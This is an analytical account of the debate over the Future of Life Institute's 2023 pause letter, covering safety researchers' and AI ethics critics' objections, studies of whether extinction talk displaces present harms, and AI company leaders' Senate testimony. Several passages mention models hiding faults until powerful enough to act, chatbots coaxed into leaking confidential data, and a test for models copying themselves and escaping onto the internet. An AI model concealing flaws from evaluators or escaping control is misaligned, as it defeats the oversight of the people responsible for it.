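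Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, had a more radical version of the same worry. According to Zvi, she did not believe that large language models would lead to general AI, and thought they were a distraction that made it less likely, even after allowing for the money and attention they brought to the field. If that is right, stopping work on them could only help more dangerous kinds of research. Zvi agreed that nobody who believed this should sign, but he did not believe it himself. He noted that even Yudkowsky had become less sure that language models were off the path to superintelligence after seeing what GPT-4 could do. Taylor's premise has looked weaker since then, because companies have kept building their most capable general systems on language models.

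### Barnett's critique and Grace's answer

Matthew Barnett, who worked on AI forecasting, made the fullest case against the pause in a Twitter thread that even people who liked the letter recommended. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum later summarized the thread. Barnett said the summary covered essentially all his major points and added one clarification.

Barnett started with an argument close to the substitution argument. Companies stood to make a great deal of money from better AI, and they could improve their algorithms by experimenting on smaller models. He thought that the largest experiments taught researchers little more than medium-sized ones, though the reader who summarised the thread considered this controversial. A ban on only the largest runs would therefore leave most progress untouched. Governments could restrict more than the largest runs, but such broad rules would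 be hard to write well and would have unpredictable effects.

He also thought the letter's supporters overestimated how much needed fixing. Companies had commercial reasons to make their models do what people wanted, OpenAI had put more effort into this over time, and GPT-4 seemed better aligned than GPT-2. He argued that a ban could make matters worse because it would build up an overhang (unused computing power and better methods that allow a sudden jump when a pause ends) and narrow the front-runners' lead.

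Barnett's last criticism concerned timing. He argued that society might tolerate only a limited amount of delay, in which case it should save the delay for when AI was close to being an existential threat. He expected it to be obvious when AI was becoming dangerous, so he did not think people would miss that moment. He later clarified that he had meant only that the amount of delay might be fixed, and he accepted that delaying now might make it easier to delay again. That is a considerable concession, since Tallinn and Zvi hoped a short pause would have this effect.

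Katja Grace, who led the research group AI Impacts, wrote a document that answered Barnett largely point by point. Zvi reported that she was leaning towards signing. Zvi's own reply to Barnett focused on the claim about obvious danger. He did not think anyone would know with confidence when the next step was the fatal one, and Yudkowsky had made the same point in TIME.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the danger will become visible in time to act. If it will, waiting does little harm and a pause in 2023 was premature, but if it will not, waiting for a clear sign could be fatal. Barnett's comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-2 does not settle this, because companies have a strong incentive to correct faults that their customers can see, such as insults and useless answers. The people most worried about extinction feared faults that would stay hidden until a system was powerful enough to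 act on them, and neither model could provide much evidence about those.

Another LessWrong user feared that the letter would antagonise the people building the systems, who might work faster if they thought regulation was coming. Esben Kran, of the safety group Apart Research, defended the letter point by point in the same discussion. He asked who could change the conversation among researchers if public figures like Yoshua Bengio could not. The people he had spoken to at OpenAI and DeepMind generally agreed that alignment was very important. He thought the letter was worthwhile even if nobody paused, because scientists, politicians and journalists could now cite a public statement of expert concern.

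### Safe beyond a reasonable doubt

One LessWrong user did not believe that any protocol or audit could make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", as the letter required, and described what might happen if the letter succeeded. The companies would pause, agree on some protocols and announce that these met the standard. If a researcher who had signed the letter then objected that no such protocols existed, the companies could fairly ask why the researcher had signed a letter implying that six months was enough to find them. The companies would also have good reason to doubt the researcher's word in future.

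Another user pointed out that FLI had asked for "at least" six months. If the companies never found adequate protocols, the pause would continue, so someone who thought the standard was impossible to meet could still sign in good faith. The objector admitted misreading the sentence and called this a good point.

By this reasoning a sceptic could sign honestly, but the letter becomes a request for an indefinite pause, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky wanted than to the six months in FLI's FAQ. Kran also relied on the words "at least", but he was more hopeful about the work itself. He noted that auditing, safety evaluations, watermarking and the European Union's AI law were already under way, and thought a far-sighted letter could reasonably aim high.

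The discussion also produced the useful suggestion that developers might meet the letter's standard by showing that a model is too weak to do serious damage. Testers can sometimes show this, and the Alignment Research Center had tried to find out whether it was true of GPT-4. Such tests could have allowed development to continue for some time. But testers could not yet show that a model capable of serious damage would not do it, so once models became that powerful, the standard would have worked as a ban until researchers invented a way to test for this.

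Zvi proposed that developers build a powerful system only once they were certain that they could contain it and that it posed no existential risk. His version would also have them publish a thorough risk assessment before release. This drops FLI's demand for confidence in positive effects, but "certain" is no easier to satisfy than "beyond a reasonable doubt". In October 2025, campaigners instead called for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be done safely and controllably, along with strong public support. Their statement, reproduced in the LessWrong post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, specifies who has to be convinced but not what evidence should convince them.

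The objector on LessWrong thought about it overnight and still did not sign, because of a remaining distrust of government. FLI had complained about "unelected tech leaders", but the objector often trusted those leaders' judgement more than that of elected politicians. The call for governments to impose a moratorium seemed empty, because FLI could not make governments act, and risky, because officials with large and vague powers might use them corruptly. The objector thought that, as things stood, a worried researcher could at least argue with the people who ran the laboratories. They would have signed a narrower letter that argued only for the pause, and were open to being persuaded by a realistic account of how regulation could go well.

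In Stein-Perlman's thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called JWS answered this kind of scepticism. JWS wondered whether British people trusted government more than Americans did, and doubted that no public letter and no government action would lead anywhere good. Even so, the letter's breadth was a drawback, since FLI lost at least one supporter of the pause by attaching a programme for governments to it.

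### Which danger the pause was meant to prevent

A different LessWrong user complained that the letter gave no reason for its one concrete demand, which was to stop training GPT-5. The user asked which of the dangers in FLI's rhetorical questions GPT-5 would bring about. The user argued that it would probably not cause a flood of propaganda, because OpenAI had built in safeguards and governments could produce propaganda without it. Nor would it automate all the jobs, since it could not drive a truck. If the signers expected it to replace humanity, that would be a remarkable prediction, and they should not want OpenAI to train it after six months either. The user also found the footnotes contradictory, because FLI cited both *Stochastic Parrots*, which the user took to be about how stupid language models are, and books about the risk from machines that are too clever.

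A participant in Stein-Perlman's discussion made the same complaint more mildly, writing that the letter associates GPT-4 with various risks but does not state which ones a larger model would create. Colbourn replied that OpenAI was already using GPT-4 to speed up its own work, and that if GPT-5 could build GPT-6 by itself, the process might run out of control. Another user, titotal, pointed out that the uses OpenAI had listed were support, sales, content moderation and programming. In titotal's experience, GPT-4 saved programmers some tedious work but made plenty of errors, and titotal put the chance that GPT-5 would build its successor alone at about zero. On the evidence available in March 2023, titotal had the stronger argument.

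A better defence of the pause does not rely on a forecast about GPT-5. One supporter later argued that FLI had objected to companies racing to run larger and larger experiments without reasonable assurance that the results would be safe, and had never based its request on a particular capability. Similarly, a regulator can require trials of a new drug without first naming the side effect it expects. This argument justifies testing before each new generation of models. It does less to explain why the pause should cover only systems more powerful than GPT-4, since the companies had offered no such assurance for GPT-4 either.

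Critics also disliked that FLI put propaganda, unemployment and extinction in the same paragraph. One argued that most of these questions were about how companies release and use AI, not which models they train. A pause in training would have left GPT-4 on the market, where people could still use it to write propaganda and replace workers. Zvi was confident that FLI had combined the risks on purpose, because a training pause was the only readily available step that would prepare for dealing with both near-term harms and extinction. Another defender of the letter argued that near-term dangers were serious in themselves, that they reached a wider audience, and that discussing them might make it easier to raise extinction in public. The combination still made the letter harder to sign for people who cared mainly about extinction, and it did not win over most researchers who cared mainly about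 present harms.

Two months later, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement of just one sentence, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the forum discussion of this *Statement on AI Extinction*, one person who had also signed the pause letter preferred the new text in some ways. They thought that because it made one simple and important point, a broad coalition could support it and the debate was more likely to stay on topic. But the statement had these advantages partly because it did not ask any company to stop doing anything.

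### Whether FLI should have consulted more widely

Daniel Eth, an AI governance researcher, objected to how FLI had handled the letter. According to Zvi, Eth did not oppose the letter once it existed, but considered it a mistake as executed. He thought FLI should first have consulted the effective altruism community, which included many of the people working on AI safety.

Zvi disagreed. He welcomed feedback, but he did not want a community to have a veto, especially one that in his opinion had a history of doing very little. Consultation might have taken two more months, a long time when the field was changing so fast, and the campaign could have lost momentum. He also thought that a draft would have leaked, that opponents would have attacked it before it had any famous signatures to protect it, and that the whole effort would have failed.

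His fear of leaks had some basis. Even though FLI collected signatures briefly and supposedly in private, the embargo was broken, and a LessWrong user's post about the letter stayed up for a few hours before a moderator withdrew it. But FLI could have consulted more widely without using a public forum. If it had taken a few more days and shown the draft to a few critical readers beyond the experts it had already consulted, they might have caught the problems with "beyond a reasonable doubt". Some of the people who raised those problems wanted a pause. Tallinn's account of the hurried drafting suggests that FLI put speed ahead of care.

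Other people asked why the safety community had nothing better ready. In the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post, a user called jackva said that researchers must have known for some time that public interest in AI would rise and create an opening for demands like these. MaxRa, who was fairly new to AI governance, guessed that researchers had not made public campaigning a priority, partly because they were unsure what to campaign for and partly because they could talk to policymakers directly. MaxRa also suggested that there were too few researchers, with some important topics depending on one or two extremely busy people.

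Once the letter was out, Chris Leong thought safety researchers should support it despite its faults, because people would be less willing to sign a second letter and the press would take less notice of it. MaxRa was more reluctant because he expected much more political willingness to regulate AI in the coming years and did not want to risk a lot of credibility on a text that might not be well thought through. Like others who feared the letter would look like crying wolf, he was concerned about how the next warning would be received. But he thought people who did not sign could still join the debate the letter had started and argue for something better.

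## The objection from AI ethics researchers that it aimed at the wrong risks

The safety researchers who refused to sign mostly shared FLI's fear of advanced AI. AI ethics researchers, who study how AI systems already harm people, objected to that fear, or at least to the prominence FLI gave it. They wanted governments to deal with present harms such as discrimination, misinformation and the exploitation of workers, and they thought the letter made this less likely. FLI had cited some of these critics to support its opening claim.

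### The statement by the *Stochastic Parrots* authors

The letter cites the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in its first footnote. The title refers to the idea that a language model strings words together by probability without understanding them. Four of the paper's authors replied to FLI on 31 March 2023: Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR); Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington; and Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face.

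Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with several of FLI's recommendations, including one they had made in 2021, that people should be able to tell real from synthetic media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these points and turned the discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds". They listed three existing harms that they thought the letter did not address. Companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to make products that profited a handful of firms. Synthetic media was spreading fast, reproducing existing oppression and damaging the information people rely on. Power was passing to a few people, which made inequality worse.

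Some AI ethics researchers blamed FLI's priorities on longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology. They wrote that FLI was broadly aligned with a vision of the future in which enhanced "posthumans" colonise space and create trillions of digital people. They were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed the letter. But many signers did not share the motives these researchers attributed to FLI. Yoshua Bengio had distanced himself from much longtermist writing, and most of the early signers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed worried mainly about present harms.

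Gebru and her co-authors wanted to regulate what companies do, whatever the size of their models. They wanted companies to make clear when people were looking at synthetic media, to document and disclose their training data and model designs, and to be accountable for what their products put out. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants facing "digital border walls", workers traumatised by filtering toxic output, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers. The four agreed with FLI that unelected tech leaders should not make these decisions, but they did not want academics "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley" to make them either. They objected to FLI's talk of giving society time to "adapt" because they did not see the race to build larger models as "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". They argued that companies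 had chosen the race for profit and that regulation could make them choose differently.

FLI asked for watermarking and for liability when AI causes harm, so the claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms goes too far. The criticism is fair on labour and data, because FLI proposed nothing on the pay of data workers or the use of people's work without consent, either in the letter or among its main recommendations in April. OpenAI could have observed the pause in full while selling GPT-4 and keeping its training data secret.

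### Kapoor and Narayanan's three pairs

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more detailed case on their blog, AI Snake Oil. Their post, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, came out on the same day as Yudkowsky's article. They agreed that misinformation, effects on labour and safety were three of the main risks of AI, but argued that FLI had chosen a speculative version of each and ignored one that was already hurting people.

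| Danger they thought speculative | Danger they thought real | Their evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors flood the internet with propaganda | People rely on AI tools that produce plausible falsehoods | CNET drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 |
| AI makes all jobs obsolete | AI shifts power from workers to a few companies | Image generators used artists' work without payment; workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour |
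| AI escapes human control in the long term | Existing products are insecure | Users had coaxed confidential details out of nearly every chatbot released |

On propaganda, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that writing disinformation is easy and getting people to see it is hard. Capable open-source models had been available for some time, but no prominent disinformation campaign had used them. By contrast, the *Stochastic Parrots* statement listed the explosion of synthetic media among the harms already under way. On security, Kapoor and Narayanan warned that attackers could hijack AI assistants to reveal personal data, shut down other systems or spread computer worms. None of these attacks required a model more powerful than GPT-4, so a pause in training would not prevent them.

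Kapoor and Narayanan also thought FLI had borrowed a "containment mindset" from nuclear weapons and human cloning. Language models cost vastly less to build than either, the cost was falling quickly, and many people knew how to build them. By their account, developers were no longer making most of their progress by building bigger models, and were gaining more by connecting models to one another and to outside software. Developers were also compressing models, and a four-gigabyte version of Meta's LLaMA, in the same class as GPT-3, ran on a 2020 MacBook Air. Kapoor and Narayanan preferred product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for a search engine and a medical tool. They also suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts.

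The laptop example shows that nobody can recall a model once people have copies of it. It is weaker evidence against a pause on training new models, which still took far more hardware. It does suggest that limits on the largest models only delay the spread of similar systems, in this case by about three years, when something similar to GPT-3 reached an ordinary laptop.

Product safety law would suit most of the harms in the table, and it could start with products already on sale. But it mostly applies once a company has a product to sell. That would be too late if a laboratory lost control of a system during development, so the choice between the two approaches depends partly on whether that is a reasonable fear.

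### The complaints about citations

Reuters reported that four experts whose work FLI had cited were unhappy about the letter. Three of them, Gebru, Bender and Mitchell, had written one of the cited papers together, so the four accounted for only two of the twelve works in the footnote. Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". Mitchell thought FLI was treating questionable ideas as given and promoting a narrative that benefited its own supporters. She called ignoring the harms already under way "a privilege that some of us don't have."

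The fourth was Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, who had co-written a paper arguing that existing uses of AI could affect decisions about nuclear war, climate change and other existential threats. Her work was closer to FLI's concerns than Mitchell's was, but she told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". She also found it "pretty rich" that Elon Musk had signed a letter warning of propaganda, given reports that misinformation had risen on Twitter since he bought it. She said Twitter's upcoming fees for research data had directly affected her laboratory's work on misinformation.

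Tegmark replied that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not that they endorse the letter. That rule is reasonable, but FLI did not quite follow it. The sentence says extensive research has shown that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. *Stochastic Parrots* discusses the risks but rejects that description of the systems. Dori-Hacohen argued that the danger does not depend on AI having human-competitive intelligence. FLI could have avoided both complaints by writing that AI systems, including existing ones, pose serious risks.

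Not every cited researcher objected. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, stood by the letter and told Reuters it was sensible to consider unlikely events that would be devastating. The two sides had also read much of the same research, though they disagreed about what to do with it. Kapoor and Narayanan ended their essay by recommending two papers that FLI had cited, *Stochastic Parrots* and a survey of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and others at DeepMind.

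### Whether the risks were speculative

The critics claimed that the risks FLI feared were speculative, that talking about them advertised the companies' products, and that talking about them distracted from present harms. People often treated these claims as one, but any of them could be true without the others.

Critics differed on how speculative the risks were. Gebru and her co-authors called the letter's digital minds imaginary. According to Techdirt, Narayanan called the letter's questions about AI replacing humans "nonsense", but he also tweeted that they were "valid long-term concerns" which people had repeatedly used to divert attention from present harms. Two months later, in reply to the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks have historically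 come from the people who control a technology. That view is compatible with thinking AI might one day kill people on a huge scale, because somebody would have to build and release it.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema by Blake Richards and three other AI researchers, makes another version of the objection. It accepts that people should forecast AI's near-term development, but argues that the unknowns multiply so quickly in longer forecasts that it is impractical to plan around them.

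The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered that uncertainty was no reason for calm. Its staff wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that they knew of no natural law that would prevent AI from matching people at almost any task. They admitted that they might be wrong about how soon this would happen, but said the consequences would be profound if they were right. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Laboratories were openly trying to build such systems, and he thought superintelligence might arrive before most people retired.

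The survey makes it hard to dismiss the risk as science fiction, although it shows only what researchers believe, and nobody has a record of successfully predicting extinctions. To ignore a danger this large, one would need to be confident that it is very unlikely, and "speculative" only means that the evidence is indirect. The critics had a stronger argument when they said that FLI had shown no link between this danger and the next model after GPT-4. Some safety researchers had also noticed that this link was missing.

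### Whether the letter advertised the companies' products

Kapoor and Narayanan called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates the power of the thing it criticises. FLI wrote that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". Its footnote for this claim cited only OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4 and a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, that claimed to find "sparks" of general intelligence in the model. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that a model's score on a bar exam is a poor measure of its usefulness to a lawyer. They argued that by repeating the companies' claims, FLI made those companies look like the creators of "otherworldly tools".

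They also warned that if the public believes models are dangerous weapons, companies can use that belief to justify keeping them secret, which shuts out the academics who might find their flaws. OpenAI had already given the risk of disinformation as one reason for revealing so little about GPT-4. Gebru and her co-authors argued that writing about AI systems as minds encourages people to trust their output and to blame the machine for harm instead of the company that built it.

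The Future of Life Institute answered in its FAQ that current systems, whatever one called them, were already competitive with people at a very wide variety of tasks, and that bad actors could misuse them and ordinary users could come to harm. Its examples included a drug-discovery model that researchers had used to generate designs for biochemical weapons, and a man who took his own life after "conversations" with a chatbot. Both examples show danger, but neither required a system more powerful than GPT-4, so they support the critics' preference for regulating existing products at least as well as they support a pause.

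Language models have become far more capable since 2023, so "human-competitive" looks less exaggerated now than it did then. FLI was still careless to rely so heavily on the developers' own reports. It is less clear that the letter helped the companies commercially. The claim that their products could end civilisation may have flattered them, but FLI also asked them to pause training their next models and asked governments to force them if they refused. The critics' argument is strongest if one assumes, as many of them did, that no pause would happen and the companies would keep the publicity. Neither side offered evidence that this publicity had attracted customers or investors.

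### Whether attention to extinction displaced attention to present harms

The most common claim, and the easiest to test, was that focusing on hypothetical risks takes attention away from present ones. Sarah Myers West, whose organisation studies AI's effects on society, said in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that this focus "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". To explain how this happens, Richards and his co-authors argued in Noema that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a dramatic danger can draw everyone's attention at once.

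FLI answered that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges". It pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act, for a US framework on managing AI risk and for action by US regulators against misleading claims about AI. Tegmark listed more than a dozen present or near-term harms, from bias to mass surveillance, and said he supported more focus on all of them. He wrote that keeping quiet about superintelligence for their sake would be like refusing to discuss an incoming asteroid because it distracts from climate change. The analogy holds only if superintelligence is a real threat, which the critics dispute. It also doesn't settle whether discussing superintelligence draws attention away from present harms.

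In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw the public's attention away from present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in Britain and most of the rest in the United States. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how much they would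 matter if they happened.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. In the first study, they also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas the displacement claim implies that concern about those harms should have fallen. The corresponding rise in the third study was smaller, and was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In every group in the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

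One result pointed the other way. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same correction, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold for significance. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The published P value implies that this result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small displacement effect is therefore still possible, but probably not one as large as the second study suggested.

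A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, said the paper showed that the displacement claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that talking about long-term dangers does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. The participants read five headlines and answered immediately, whereas the critics worried about months of coverage. By 2024, many people in the control group had probably also heard warnings about extinction. The ratings also don't measure how newspapers choose between stories, since a person can rate two dangers as serious, but a newspaper that gives its front page to one story has to move another off it.

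In late 2023, an AI governance analyst who sympathised more with the safety side compared Google searches before and after that spring's surge of interest in existential risk. Searches for prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose. In a simple statistical model, interest in existential risk had no clear effect on interest in most related topics, though it was associated with somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The analyst called this weak evidence because the model could not rule out other causes.

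Work on present harms also continued to receive funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, having given it $1 million over three years in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million on efforts that mostly concerned present harms. However, foundations often plan grants months ahead, and nobody knows what they would have given without the extinction debate.

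None of this shows what happened to lawmakers' agendas, which worried the critics most. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, argued that putting hypothetical dangers above existing harms shifts "valuable resources and legislative attention". Legislatures have limited hearings, expert staff and debate time, and lobbyists and party leaders influence how they use them. A committee may therefore spend its year on catastrophic risk even if the public is still worried about bias. To test whether legislative attention shifted, researchers would have to trace how bills and hearings changed and estimate what lawmakers would have done otherwise.

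Events in 2023 offer evidence both for and against this objection. President Biden's executive order on AI in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to addressing present harms. A House of Lords committee later found apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But the committee also thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

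Knowing whether concern about extinction takes attention away from other problems would not settle the dispute. If AI might cause human extinction within decades, that risk deserves attention even if other problems get less, but if the danger is imaginary, time spent on it is wasted even when nothing else is neglected. Both sides would have done better to argue about how likely and how serious each harm was.

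### Whether the critics have changed their view

In October 2026, after winning the Right Livelihood Award, often called the "alternative Nobel", Gebru told Democracy Now! in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that technology leaders were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. She said they were lobbying to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws, and called the result "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A month later, in Duran's interview *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she put more weight on the environmental damage from data centres, which she said were not really necessary. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna restated the original objection in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, citing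 wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination.

Kapoor and Narayanan have kept their basic view but now give more space to catastrophe. They went on to argue that AI is a "normal technology", which society can adapt to as it has to others. They proposed resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks and adapt, as the way to handle potentially catastrophic risks. In a later guide to that argument on their renamed blog, AI as Normal Technology, they wished they had made clearer that resilience also matters for harms that are spread more widely. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and several co-authors then compared the pair's view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. They found considerable agreement on near-term policy but fundamental disagreement about AI's long-term direction.

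The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has moved some way towards its critics. In October 2023 it joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in calling for three US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which it published in March 2026, warns against replacing people with AI in ever more roles and "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions". The *Stochastic Parrots* authors had accused FLI of neglecting this concentration of power.

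## Why the leading AI companies did not join

Some ethics researchers suspected that the pause letter would help the AI companies by advertising their products, but the heads of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. Meyer (2023) noted in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google said little in the first days. Some weeks later, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Request to AGI organizations*, asked OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to publish their views on a pause, because none was known to have done so. The best evidence of the companies' reasons is what their leaders said in interviews and to the US Senate.

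### What the leaders said

In OpenAI's first response, spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company had spent more than six months working on GPT-4's safety and alignment. But OpenAI did that work after training GPT-4 and before releasing it, whereas FLI wanted a halt to training the next model.

Sam Altman responded by video at an MIT event on 13 April 2023. He said that caution and increasing rigour about safety were important, but that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023). An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. Altman said that it was not and would not "for some time", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. He also complained that FLI had left out the safety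 problems of what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. That month, Meyer (2023) quoted him as saying that the era of "giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways.

Altman was right about both the vagueness and the omission. His forecast about giant models was wrong, since companies went on to use far more computing power for training. His statement about GPT-5 also weakens his case, because if OpenAI had no plans to train it soon, a six-month pause would have barely disrupted the company's work. OpenAI more likely refused because it did not want to make a public promise, let outsiders check its compliance and then face demands for a longer pause, though Altman did not say this.

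Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was friendlier. He thought the spirit of the letter was good and that it was meant to start a conversation. On the podcast Hard Fork, an interviewer asked why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to take a break. "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" he replied. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he saw no effective way to pause "without getting governments involved". He wanted governments to regulate AI, and to do it well, but he did not ask them to impose a moratorium.

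Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, later said he had not signed because "a six-month moratorium doesn't help". He said the whole world, including China, would have had to stop, and asked who would have monitored it. He also thought a pause could make things worse. If chips and data centres kept improving during a ten-year moratorium, he argued, a gifted programmer in a garage could have the computing power of a data centre by the time it ended. He saw some hope in the current race because it had only a few leaders, who all knew one another.

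Hassabis was describing an overhang, and its severity would depend heavily on the length of the pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2023), estimated in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that the speed of chips was doubling every one to two years and the efficiency of algorithms roughly every year. If both trends continued through a pause, the same number of chips would be up to twice as useful for training after six months, and between about 33,000 and a million times as useful after ten years. The garage example is therefore a good argument against a decade-long halt that lets chip development and research continue, but a poor one against a six-month pause. And if the leading developers were few and knew one another, a short pause should have been easier to arrange.

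### The exchange in the Senate

On 16 May 2023, Altman, Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified under oath before a Senate subcommittee. Senator Josh Hawley listed harms that AI might cause, from lost jobs to damaged elections. He then asked whether the technology leaders were right to call for a six-month moratorium on "any further AI development".

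Marcus, who had signed the letter, corrected him, saying that about 27,000 people had signed and that they wanted to stop only systems like GPT-5, not all research. But when Hawley asked whether he endorsed the moratorium, Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He was not sure that companies needed to pause training, but he wanted them to hold back deployment until they had made a good safety case, which is an argument that a system's benefits outweigh its harms and that outside scientists can review. He said a company might release a model to a million people, or ten million, and find the problems before it reached a hundred million.

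Altman told Hawley that "the frame of the letter is wrong". He thought the important things were audits, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and safety standards that a model had to pass before training. He did not want "a calendar-clock pause". He asked whether companies that paused for six months would then pause for another six or come up with some rules. He expected OpenAI to find something one day that it did not understand and to need to pause, but he did not yet see a reason to hold off training the next model. He added that the company had no plans to train GPT-5 in the following six months.

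Altman was right to ask what would happen after six months, because FLI had been inconsistent about how long the pause should last. But his own proposal was also incomplete, because nobody had yet agreed on the standards he wanted models to pass before training. Hawley saw this and asked Montgomery whether a pause would help people develop such protocols. She replied that she was not sure how practical a pause would be, but that safety protocols should be a priority.

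Other senators rejected the idea outright. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that "the world won't wait" and that America's adversaries were moving ahead. Cory Booker said "Nobody's pausing". Marcus, the only signer on the panel, agreed that a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed to call attention to the problems and to get people to put more effort into trustworthy AI. Hawley had by then moved on to his own idea, a law that would let people harmed by AI sue the companies, and nobody else at the hearing argued for a pause.

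### What the companies proposed instead

At the hearing, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including one for whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results. He thought a threshold based on training compute was the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, but he would have preferred one based on dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

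Altman wanted the burden of regulation to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and to spare start-ups and open-source developers. He warned that badly designed rules could slow American companies enough for China to make faster progress. Marcus also warned of regulatory capture, in which rules would do little except keep out small competitors.

Dario Amodei testified in July, beside Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the pause letter. He did not mention the letter, but he gave three reasons why someone so worried about AI would build it. The benefits could be enormous, for example in treating cancer. If the United States gave up the technology, its adversaries would take over. And the best ways of reducing the dangers of powerful AI often required powerful AI, so a company at the frontier was well placed to develop those methods and to warn others. The third reason,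 which is also convenient for a company that wants to build more capable models, conflicts most directly with the letter, because a pause would have kept safety researchers from working with such models.

Amodei was most concerned about the next two to three years. Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could help someone cause a biological disaster. Current models could fill in some of the difficult steps, but only incompletely and unreliably. If progress continued, he saw a substantial risk that models would soon fill in all of them unless companies added safeguards. He recommended protecting the whole supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the trained models on companies' servers, which thieves might steal. He also wanted compulsory safety tests at regular points during training and before release, and public money for research on how to test.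 He admitted that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary.

Both men were proposing a conditional pause, in which companies commit to stop only if a stated trigger is met, such as a model failing a safety test. FLI wanted companies to stop first and start again once they had good safety protocols. A conditional pause avoids needless delay if the tests are good. But Amodei told the senators that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and that it was hard to find all of a system's bad behaviour without releasing it widely. A model could therefore pass every test and still be dangerous, which was a reason to take more time before building the next one.

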